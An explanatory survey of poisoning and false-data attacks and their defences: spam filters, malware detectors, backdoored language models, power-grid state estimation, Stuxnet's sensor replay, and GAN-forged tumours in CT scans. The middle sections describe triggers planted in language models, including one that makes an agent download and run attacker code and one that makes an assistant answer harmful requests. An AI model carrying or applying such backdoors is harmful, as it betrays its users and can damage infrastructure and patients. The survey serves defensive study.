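The early experiments used spam filters. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests from 2004 in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent, and in another it fell from 94 to 84 per cent.

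The 2008 experiment mentioned earlier went further. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that judged messages by their words. Let s be the share of spam that contains a certain word and h the share of legitimate mail that contains it. The filter's basic spam score for the word is

P = s / (s + h)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a project's name appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The name's score is 0.09, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker now sends 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary, including this name. The name has then appeared in 103 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 50 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, would also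 start at 0.09 but rise only to 0.23. The attack therefore raises the scores of rare words most, and these are often the words that mark a message as legitimate.

SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail when 101 attack messages made up about 1 per cent of its training set. The attacker knew only the language of the victim's mail, and used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. However, counting messages understates the attack's size. At 2 per cent of messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail combined, so a simple check on message length might have caught it.

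Later researchers applied the idea to malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) mentions an earlier attack on Malheur, a program that groups malware by its behaviour. When poisoned samples made up 5 per cent of the data, Malheur merged all 40 groups into one. This is the closest experiment to the VirusTotal case, which also involved sorting malware into families, but the samples used against Malheur were carefully designed to bridge the gaps between groups.

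Kozák and Jureček compared two ways of poisoning a malware detector's training data, one using malware altered to look harmless and the other using harmless programs altered to look malicious. They had originally made both kinds of file to fool trained classifiers, and reused them without optimising them for poisoning. They set the threshold of the detector, a set of gradient-boosted trees, so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless files.

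Poisoning had little effect when all the poison came from a single tool. At 10 per cent contamination (100 per cent would mean replacing every file in one class), detection ranged from about 60 to 64 per cent, depending on the tool. The unpoisoned detector's rate was 62.44 per cent, so some poisoned detectors did slightly better.

Results were more consistent in a larger test, with 30,000 training files and poison from several tools. Altered harmless files did more damage than altered malware at all five thresholds tested, though never by more than 2.2 percentage points. At one threshold, detection was 83.88 per cent with altered harmless files and 86.07 per cent with altered malware. Kozák and Jureček conclude that companies should watch for both kinds of poison, which seems fair, but they tested only one type of detector. Their results also suggest that a batch of mechanically altered files,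 like those on VirusTotal, may do little harm unless someone designed it to.

### Making it flag chosen harmless items

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will contain can try to block only that message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving rival bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their staff. Once the filter has been trained on this spam, it is likely to block the rivals' bids.

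The researchers tried this against 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a message's words changed its classification 60 per cent of the time. With 100 attack messages, an attacker who guessed half of the words succeeded 32 per cent of the time. These attacks needed more messages than the dictionary attack, but the victim would have little reason to suspect the filter because other mail would arrive as usual.

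### Planting a backdoor in a malware detector

Severi and colleagues planted backdoors without controlling any labels. They gave thousands of harmless files the same unusual combination of feature values, for example a certain file size together with a certain number of sections of one type. A detector trained on these files learned to treat the combination as a sign that a file was harmless, so the attacker could disguise malware by giving it the same values.

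The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among a file's features to show which matter most. They tested the attack on detectors trained with 600,000 Windows programs from the EMBER collection. The table gives results for gradient-boosted trees. The last column is the share of malware carrying the trigger that the detector still caught, counting only files it would have caught without the poisoning.

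| What the attacker knew | What the attacker could change | Training data poisoned | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and all the training data | Any features (8 used) | 1% | under 3% |
| A substitute model | Any features (16 used) | 1% | about 18% |
| The model's answers to queries | 17 features editable in real files | 1% | 45% |
| A substitute model and a fifth of the data | The same 17 features, with a less conspicuous trigger | 1% | about 89% |
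| The same | The same | 4% | about 60% |

The strongest attacks changed accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor. A neural network was harder to attack and needed a larger trigger. It still detected about 5 per cent of the marked malware when the trigger had 32 features.

The weaker results near the bottom of the table are closer to what a real attacker could expect, though even in those tests the attacker knew which features the detector used. The researchers also built a tool to apply the trigger to actual programs. Harmless programs that the tool managed to alter always kept their "harmless" label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the altered malware still worked. This failure rate may not matter much to an attacker who can test each file before using it.

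The attack also worked on detectors for PDF files, with 1.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, and for Android apps, with 2 per cent. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) later presented a selective backdoor attack on malware classifiers.

### Language models: 250 documents

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

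They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random words and word fragments. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

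The trigger made a model produce gibberish, but the model otherwise wrote normally. It did not make the model reveal secrets, obey harmful requests or carry out an attacker's commands. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

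Souly and colleagues also poisoned that later stage, known as fine-tuning. This trigger was more dangerous because it made an assistant answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which companies usually select privately.

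Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor could survive later training. They poisoned only the initial training text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

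When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, failed this test on 92.7 per cent of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. A user's own request could contain such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the model failed on 10.5 per cent of prompts. Smaller models were less vulnerable. The file path worked on 51.9 per cent of prompts for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion.

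These results limit what one can conclude from the figure of 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they used 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on the training that follows. It may also depend on when the model sees them, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number stays constant as training sets grow.

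Attacks on fine-tuning need far less poisoned data. In *PoisonForge* (2026), 10 poisoned examples, 1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, gave attacks an average success rate of 38.8 per cent across 12 models. In 11 of the models, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

### Testing new data before accepting it

A defender can measure what a new piece of training data does to a detector before letting it in. Nelson and colleagues did this for each new message:

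1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare their errors on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat with four other random draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is too great.

Each dictionary attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. A cut-off between these values rejected every attack message and no ordinary ones, though the researchers tested only 120 ordinary spam messages.

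The test failed against spam aimed at a single future message. The harm appears only when that message arrives, and the 50 test messages may include nothing like it. A backdoor should also escape the test, because the defender's test files don't contain the trigger. Testing millions of new files one at a time would be too expensive, so a company would have to test them in large batches, where a few poisoned files have less visible effects.

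### Removing outliers

Poisoned files may also stand out from the rest of the training data. Severi and colleagues tried three ways of finding them, and an isolation forest worked best. It repeatedly splits the data at random points. An unusual file tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the defender removes the files that separate soonest.

The isolation forest found all 6,000 poisoned files when the triggers were made of rare values, and the detector again caught about 99 per cent of the marked malware. The isolation forest also discarded about 11,000 of the 300,000 harmless training files. But the method worked only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

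It also failed when the trigger consisted of values that many harmless files already shared, removing only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files along with 8,927 genuine ones. But this less conspicuous trigger was weaker, and the tree-based detector still caught 83 per cent of the marked malware without any defence. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one.

Other methods examine the finished model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a defender can try to reconstruct possible triggers, or remove neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrain the network. Severi and colleagues considered these methods hard to adapt to malware detectors because researchers had designed them for neural networks that classify images.

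Poisoned text can be especially hard to filter. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the most effective documents looked like normal technical writing and stated the false rule as a fact. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite every example before fine-tuning. This could remove an exact trigger phrase, but a faithful rewrite might well preserve a false rule stated in plain prose.

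### Limiting the influence of any one source

A company can cap the amount of training data it accepts from one account or website. A cap of 600 files per account, for example, would force an attacker to use at least ten accounts to submit the 6,000 files used against the EMBER detectors. The company could also count near-identical files as one. The VirusTotal variants, which had equivalent strings and identical compile times, would then have had little influence.

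An attacker who varies the files can get around either rule without much difficulty if accounts are free. A cap also does little against an attack that needs only 250 documents. Even a reputable source can contain poisoned data if the public can edit it. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of a training set's Wikipedia text.

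### A vote among separately trained models

Some defences give a certified bound, a proof that a limited number of poisoned files cannot change a verdict. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists one by Levine and Feizi (2021) as an example of a defence used during training. The defender divides the training data into separate shares, trains a model on each and combines their verdicts by vote. A fixed rule assigns each file to a share based only on the file's content, so adding one file never moves another to a different share.

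Suppose nine models examine a malicious file, and seven vote "malicious" and two "harmless". Each poisoned file that the attacker adds enters only one share and can therefore change at most one vote. One poisoned file could reduce the majority to 6–3 and two could reduce it to 5–4, but the verdict would still be "malicious". With three, the vote could become 4–5 and the file would pass. In general, if the winning verdict has a votes and the other has b, the result is safe from r added files as long as

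a − r > b + r

In the example, a is 7 and b is 2, so r can be at most 2. The proof holds for any kind of poison, including backdoors, whether or not the defender recognises it.

This defence can guarantee a verdict against only a small number of poisoned files. To guarantee one against 6,000, the defender would need more than 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 of the 600,000 files in EMBER's training set, too few to train a good detector. With only nine models, the 6,000 files would make up about 1 per cent of each model's training data, which might be enough to plant the backdoor in all nine.

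Splitting the data might work better when the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. If a company divided its text among three language models, each would get about 83 of 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. But the attacker could publish 750, and the company would have to train and run three models.

### Trusted test data and rollback

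A company can also keep a collection of carefully checked files that it never uses for training. Before releasing a new version of its detector, it runs both the new and old versions on these files. If the new version does worse, the company keeps or restores the old one (rollback) and looks for the cause in the training data added since the old version. The company's own analysts need to label the files, because labels copied from other products could contain the same errors as the training data.

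This should catch an attack like the one on SpamBayes, which caused errors in all kinds of legitimate mail, but a backdoored model can easily pass. The poisoned models in *PoisonForge* scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned version of the largest model averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests after initial training, and the clean version averaged 58.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky ones. That can stop a harmful command whatever triggered it, but it does not help when a malware detector gives a wrong verdict, because there is no command to check.

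Rollback also depends on knowing when the poisoned data arrived. If it entered a year ago, every version since then may contain the backdoor, and the last clean version will not have been trained on the past year's new malware. MITRE advises developers to record where each dataset came from and every change made to it. With such records, a company that discovers a poisoned source can remove that source's files and retrain on the rest.

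## False meter readings that pass a power grid's checks

The standard check on a power grid's meter readings compares them with one another. It does not learn from examples, so an attacker cannot corrupt it by poisoning training data. In 2009, however, three computer scientists showed that an attacker who knows how the grid is connected can pass the check by choosing false readings that agree perfectly with one another.

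### How operators estimate the state of a grid

A grid's control centre needs to know the voltage at every bus, a junction where power lines meet generators or customers. Alternating voltage rises and falls in a wave, so it has a size and a phase angle, which describes the wave's timing. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Engineers call the full set of voltages the state of the grid, because they can use it to calculate the flow on every line.

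Meters measure voltages, power flows and the power entering or leaving each bus, but all have small errors and some break down. Operators therefore install more meters than they need, and a state estimation program finds the grid state that best fits all the readings. Operators use this estimate to decide how much each power station should generate and to check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. A wrong estimate could lead them to overload a line that seems to have spare capacity.

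A simplified version, known as the DC model, treats only the phase angles as unknown:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknowns and e the meter errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. It depends on which lines connect which buses and on the electrical properties of those lines. With more readings than unknowns, usually no state fits every reading exactly, so the program calculates a compromise:

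x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. If the estimate x̂ were exactly right and the meters had no errors, the readings would be Hx̂. The residual test measures how far the actual readings are from these, and raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Operators set the threshold τ from the known accuracy of their meters so that ordinary errors rarely exceed it, for example only 5 per cent of the time. After an alarm, the program can discard the reading that fits worst and try again.

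Suppose a grid has two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, and three equally accurate meters that read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The third could measure the flow on a line between two buses. If the unknowns are 5 and 3, perfect meters read (5, 3, 2). If an attacker changes the first reading to 6, no state fits (6, 3, 2), because 6 − 3 is not 2. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = (5.67, 3.33), which predicts readings of (5.67, 3.33, 2.33). Each actual reading differs from its prediction by a third, so the residual is √(3 × ⅓²), or about 0.58. If the threshold were 0.3, the operator would get an alarm, though with only three meters the program could not identify the false reading.

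### False readings that agree with one another

The attacker can avoid the alarm by also changing the third reading from 2 to 3. The readings (6, 3, 3) then fit the state (6, 3) exactly, so the residual is 0.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a grid of any size. Let a be the list of changes to the readings and c the error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate. The attack passes the test if

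a = Hc

In the example, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1). The proof is short. Adding Hc to the readings moves the estimate from x̂ to exactly x̂ + c, so the new residual is

‖z + a − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual is the same as it would have been without the attack, however large c is. Lowering the threshold does not help detect it, because the false readings are the ones the same meters, with the same errors, would have produced if the grid had been in the state x + c.

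An attacker can usually change only some of the meters. The change must be zero at every other meter, and each of those meters puts one condition on c. An attacker with k of the m meters must therefore satisfy m − k conditions with n unknowns, so an attack certainly exists if k is greater than m − n. In the example, any two meters are enough. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker would need more than 800 meters for this guarantee. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because changing the angle at one bus affects only the readings at that bus, on its lines and at neighbouring buses. In most cases, Liu, Ning and Reiter needed only 10 meters to add a chosen error to one chosen unknown.

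They acknowledged that the attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker has to know H, perhaps by breaking into the control centre, and has to alter the readings before the program uses them. The full AC model of a grid adds another difficulty because its readings depend on the state through nonlinear functions, written h(x). The attack becomes a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), so the attacker also needs the operator's current estimate x̂, which is difficult to obtain in practice according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026).

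### Protecting some of the meters

An operator can block the attack by securing enough of the right meters. If only the third meter in the example is secure, the attacker must keep x₁ − x₂ at 2 but can still raise both unknowns by 1 and report (6, 4, 2), three readings that agree with each other. If the first two meters are secure, the attacker cannot change either unknown without causing a disagreement, and a false third reading would show up in the residual.

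In general, the operator needs to secure as many meters as there are unknowns, chosen so that their readings determine all the unknowns. The 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, because one bus serves as the reference, so the operator would have to secure 299 of its 1,122 meters, or about 27 per cent.

A secure meter needs tamper-resistant hardware and a way to authenticate its readings, so the control centre can check that nobody altered them on the way. Operators can also verify some of the unknowns with phasor measurement units, which measure phase angles directly. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, say both options have high capital costs. Authentication also cannot show that a meter measured correctly.

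### Learning the grid from recorded readings

An attacker can use recorded data in place of H. In the three-meter example, true readings satisfy z₁ − z₂ − z₃ = 0, apart from meter errors. Someone with enough old readings could discover this rule without knowing anything about the grid, and then choose false readings that obey it. For the DC model, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can find linear rules like this one, so the attacker doesn't need a neural network.

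The rules of the AC model are nonlinear and harder to learn. Some researchers have used autoencoders, neural networks that compress data into a short code and then reconstruct the data from it. The attacker alters the code, hoping the reconstruction will match some other possible state of the grid. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that this can fail even if the autoencoder reconstructs every true reading perfectly. Their example uses a squared quantity, which can never be negative. Suppose the encoder takes the cube root and the decoder cubes the result, so that 8 becomes 2 and then 8 again. If the attacker lowers the code from 2 to −1, the decoder produces −1, which is impossible. Xiao and Weng therefore build the general form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every AC grid, into the decoder.

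*GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 generative models on simulated grids. On a 14-bus grid, at least 86.6 per cent of each model's attacks passed the residual test, although attacks were easier to detect when the attacker knew less about the grid. On a 30-bus grid, the paper's method of imposing physical constraints backfired, cutting the success rate from about 55 per cent to less than 2 per cent. A final correction raised it to 100 per cent, but that correction uses H to turn the model's output into the form Hc. The perfect score therefore follows from the 2009 theorem and does not show what a model can do without H.

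False readings generated by a learned model can also contain too little noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested three learned attacks on simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. The attacker had old readings but no model of the grid, and could replace everything the control centre received. The residual test caught only 1 to 5 per cent of the attacks and gave false alarms about 4 per cent of the time. However, the false readings had abnormally small residuals. On the larger grid, the typical residual score (the weighted sum of squared residuals) was 355 for normal readings and between 8 and 16 for false ones.

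This happens because a network trained to minimise its squared error learns to produce the average reading for a given situation. It cannot predict each meter's random error, so it mostly leaves the errors out, and its readings agree with each other better than real ones do. Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a second threshold, which raises an alarm when the residual is too small. The new test caught 89 to 99 per cent of the attacks, again with about 4 per cent false alarms. It adds little computation because the control centre already calculates the residual.

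The test did less well under other assumptions about the meters, catching only 70 per cent of attacks when the simulated errors of different meters were correlated. The study left out adaptive attackers, who might get past the lower threshold by adding random errors of the right size.

### Evading learned detectors

Since readings of the form Hc pass the residual test, researchers have trained classifiers to detect other signs of an attack, such as unusual patterns in the readings. An attacker may be able to evade these classifiers too. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew both H and the classifier. The attacker starts with a false data injection that the classifier would detect, then searches for the smallest further change that makes the classifier label the readings normal. This change must also be H multiplied by a vector, so that the readings still pass the residual test.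 Four standard defences, including two kinds of adversarial training, detected none of the attacks when the attacker could adapt to them.

Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much less information in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated the 300-bus grid with a year of demand data from PJM, a US grid operator, and placed sensors at 87 buses. The attacker could read and alter only the compromised sensors and knew neither H nor the operator's detectors. The attacker's program learned from those sensors' past readings how power and voltage normally vary together. A GAN then produced false readings that roughly followed the same relationships.

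The researchers tested four levels of access, from 9 compromised sensor sites to all 87. On average, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 84 per cent of the time and the residual test 83 per cent of the time. The detectors had been trained on examples of this attack and seven others, and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of normal hours. With only 9 compromised sites, the attack evaded the learned detectors 82 per cent of the time.

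The false readings mostly changed where demand appeared to be. The errors at individual buses added up to 22 per cent of total demand, but overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so a check on the total would have shown little. The study did not simulate how operators would have responded, so the effect on a working grid is unknown.

Detectors that also checked whether the readings obeyed the physics of the grid did better. Random changes to the readings evaded one detector 90 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent once the detector included these checks. The new attack still evaded the strongest detector of this type 74 per cent of the time.

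These rates are for single hours, and an attacker may need to deceive the operator for longer. If each hour were independent, an attack with an 84 per cent chance of evading a detector each hour would have almost a 90 per cent chance of causing at least one alarm within 12 hours. But at least one false alarm would occur in almost half of all normal 12-hour periods, so the operator might not take a single alarm seriously.

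### Changing the grid to expose false readings

Moving target defence changes H so that the attacker's knowledge is out of date. Some grids have devices that can do this by changing a line's reactance, which determines how much power flows along the line for a given difference in phase angle.

In the three-meter example, if the operator raises the line's reactance by a quarter, the third meter reads 0.8(x₁ − x₂). If the unknowns stay at 5 and 3, the true readings are (5, 3, 1.6). An attacker who still uses the old H adds (1, 0, 1) and produces (6, 3, 2.6), but with first readings of 6 and 3, the third should now be 2.4. The residual is about 0.13, which ordinary meter errors might hide. If the operator doubles the reactance instead, the same attack leaves a residual of about 0.41.

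However, the attack that adds (1, 1, 0) still works. It raises both unknowns equally, which leaves their difference unchanged, so the third reading stays correct whatever the line's reactance. The operator therefore has to choose carefully which lines to alter.

Larger changes to the reactances expose more attacks but raise the cost of generation, which operators normally set the reactances to minimize. So that smaller changes would suffice, Chen and colleagues combined them with ten differently trained classifiers that decided by majority vote. The table shows results for the 14-bus grid against an attacker who knew the original classifier and the grid as it was before the changes.

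| Defence | Attacks detected | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers, no line changes | 94.2% | none |
| Small line changes and the residual test | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large line changes and the residual test | over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small line changes and ten classifiers | over 99% | 0.1% |

For a grid that spends $1 billion a year on generation, the last option would cost $1 million a year, and the large line changes would cost $16 million. These figures leave out the cost of the devices, which Chen and colleagues assumed the grid already had on 7 of its 20 lines.

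An attacker who learns from recorded readings could eventually learn the new H too. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that changing the lines every few hours is often enough to prevent this. That schedule may be hard to sustain. *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (2026) notes that the changes also affect voltages and power flows, and it assumes limits on how often the devices can switch. Most existing methods also choose a single fixed plan for each set of operating conditions, according to *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026). An attacker who had recorded the grid under the same conditions before might already have the right data.

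### Stuxnet and attacks outside the laboratory

Stuxnet, the best-known real case of false readings in an industrial plant, involved no machine learning. The malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fragile centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Langner reconstructed the attack from the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). An early version of the malware, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal in 2007, infected the controllers that operated the centrifuges' valves and read their pressure sensors.

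The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. It then closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges, and replayed the recording in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The control-room screens and any automatic alarms received the recorded values, so everything appeared normal. The security company Symantec also describes this replay in its own analysis. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware also recalibrated the separate devices meant to release excess pressure, so that they treated any pressure as normal.

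A later version, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It suspended the normal control program and did not replay recordings, although many accounts say that it did. Any screen showing the speed would have kept displaying the last stored value, which looked right because the speed was normally constant. Langner cautions that the damage is unclear, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

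A replay could also get past a grid's residual test. If every meter repeats yesterday's readings, the change is

a = z_old − z_now ≈ H(x_old − x_now)

Replaying recorded readings changes the current ones by a vector of the form Hc, apart from meter errors. The attacker doesn't need to know H, and because the recording contains real meter errors, it should also pass the test for readings that are too clean. But the attacker would have to control nearly all the meters, and could only show the operator states that the grid had been in before.

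There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of false data injection against a working grid's state estimation. Razzaque and Hira call real attacks "rare and concealed" but do not identify one. The incidents they list are of other kinds. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. In 2022, attackers deployed malware called Industroyer2 against Ukrainian substations, and a group called Volt Typhoon gained hidden access to critical infrastructure in the United States. People do tamper with household electricity meters, but this is fraud against a supplier. Liu, Ning and Reiter mention an online video that taught viewers how to halve their bills this way.

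The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would leave the residual normal. But intruders who want to cause a blackout have little reason to falsify dozens of readings if they can already control circuit breakers. False data would be more useful to someone who wanted to stay hidden, for instance while manipulating electricity prices.

### A secret test signal

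Recorded readings cannot respond to what the operator does now, so a defender can add small, secret random variations to the commands sent to valves, pumps or generators and check whether the readings respond.

Suppose that each second a controller adds a new random number w to its normal command u. A genuine pressure reading will rise and fall slightly with w, but a recording made earlier will show almost no correlation with it.

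The check takes time because other variations partly hide the response. Suppose the correlation with genuine readings is 0.2. Over N readings, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N. For 0.2 to be three times that size, the defender needs 225 readings, or almost four minutes at one reading per second. With a stronger signal that raised the correlation to 0.4, the defender would need only about 56 readings, but the signal would also disturb the process more. The process at Natanz could have tolerated little extra disturbance, because even a slight rise in pressure could make enrichment less efficient.

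An attacker who can see the commands and knows how the process responds to them can add the expected response to the recording. Stuxnet's loop did not do this, so it would have failed the check. But its code ran on the controller, between the control program and the valves, so a more elaborate version could have read the test signal and imitated the response. To prevent this, the defender would have to send the signal and check the readings through equipment that the malware had not infected.

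The test signal also does not expose an attacker who adds Hc to live readings, because the altered readings still contain the genuine response and the correlation remains.

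## Medical scans with tumours added or removed

A forged tumour has to fit the tissue around it, just as false meter readings have to agree with one another to pass a power grid's checks. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model to make such forgeries in CT scans, which are three-dimensional images computed from X-rays. The model added lung cancer to scans of healthy people and removed it from scans of people who had it. Three radiologists read the altered scans and accepted nearly all of them as genuine.

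An attacker might add a tumour to a politician's scan to make them withdraw from an election, or add an injury to a scan to claim on insurance. Removing a tumour from a scan could leave a patient untreated until it was too late.

### How an attacker could reach the scans

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The computer that runs the scanner sends each scan over the hospital's network to a central server, where radiologists retrieve it. An attacker who controls the server can alter every scan in the hospital, while one who controls a radiologist's computer can alter only the scans opened on it. These systems are hard to isolate because other departments need the images. In 2019, a quick search found 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet.

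Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital's defences with its permission. They entered the radiology department at night, after cleaners had opened the doors, and hid a small computer on the connection between a CT scanner and the network. This took 30 seconds, and they could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room. They scanned a medical dummy to confirm that they could intercept and alter the images.

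The hospital's network sent each scan twice, once unencrypted and once using TLS, a standard encryption protocol. The contents of the TLS copy were readable anyway. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

### How the model rewrites a small region

A lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, which was far too many for a GAN to generate at once. The program therefore changes only a small part of the scan:

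1. It chooses a place for a new tumour, or finds an existing one, and copies a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels around it.
2. It blanks out the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels and keeps the rest as context.
3. The GAN's generator fills the gap.
4. The program blends the result into the original scan.

During training, the discriminator received each filled gap together with its surroundings. It could reject a realistic tumour that did not join up with the nearby airways, so the generator had to learn to match the surroundings. The researchers trained one GAN on nodules (small round growths) at least 10 millimetres across, so that it would always fill the gap with something resembling cancer. They trained another on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres, so that it would always produce healthy-looking tissue. The training data came from 888 freely available scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train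 on one graphics card.

Resizing the cube blurs it, so the program adds random noise to match the grain of the original scan. It then calculates each voxel's final value as a weighted average:

new value = W × generated value + (1 − W) × original value

W lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards the edge of the cube. Suppose the generated voxels have a value of 40, typical of soft tissue, and the originals −800, typical of air-filled lung. Near the centre, where W might be 0.9, the new value is −44. Near the edge, where W might be 0.1, it is −716, so the tumour fades into the lung without a visible border. W also depends on density, so the program copies the tumour but little of the generated air around it.

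A simpler method, in which the researchers automatically pasted real tumours from other patients into ten scans, failed to deceive one of the radiologists. Asked to tell these scans from ten with genuine cancer, the radiologist identified all ten forgeries, but also judged three genuine scans to be fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong grain.

### The reader study

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. The researchers also tested an AI screening tool that had won a US$1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. In the blind trial, each reader examined 80 scans, of which 30 had cancer added, 30 had it removed and 20 were unaltered. The researchers told the radiologists about the tampering only after this trial. The radiologists then looked for forgeries in 20 more scans, five of each kind.

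The table shows how often the attack succeeded, meaning that the reader diagnosed a cancer the program had added or found no cancer in a patient whose cancer the program had removed.

| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned | 89 of 90 readings (99%) | 81 of 90 readings (90%) |
| AI tool | 30 of 30 scans (100%) | 26 of 30 scans (87%) |
| Radiologists, warned | 60% of 15 readings | 87% of 15 readings |

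The paper's figures are inconsistent. The first two rows use the counts in its results table, but according to its text, the blind success rate for removals was 94 or 95.8 per cent and the attack fooled the AI tool completely. The last row uses the percentages in the introduction. The results section gives 70 and 90 per cent, apparently because its average includes the AI tool, which the attack always fooled, as a fourth reader.

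The radiologists diagnosed the unaltered scans correctly in 59 of 60 readings, so carelessness cannot explain the results. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The warning helped the radiologists detect added tumours, partly because one of them noticed a pattern that revealed several. It made little difference to detecting removals, perhaps because a removal leaves nothing unusual to examine. The warned radiologists also suspected some genuine scans. With only 15 readings of each kind, one different answer would have changed a percentage by almost seven points.

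### Deceiving everyone or only the machine

An attacker could instead use the gradient-sign calculation to add noise too faint for a person to notice, causing a diagnostic classifier to misclassify the scan. A radiologist would still see the tumour, and the mismatch with the software's result could expose the attack.

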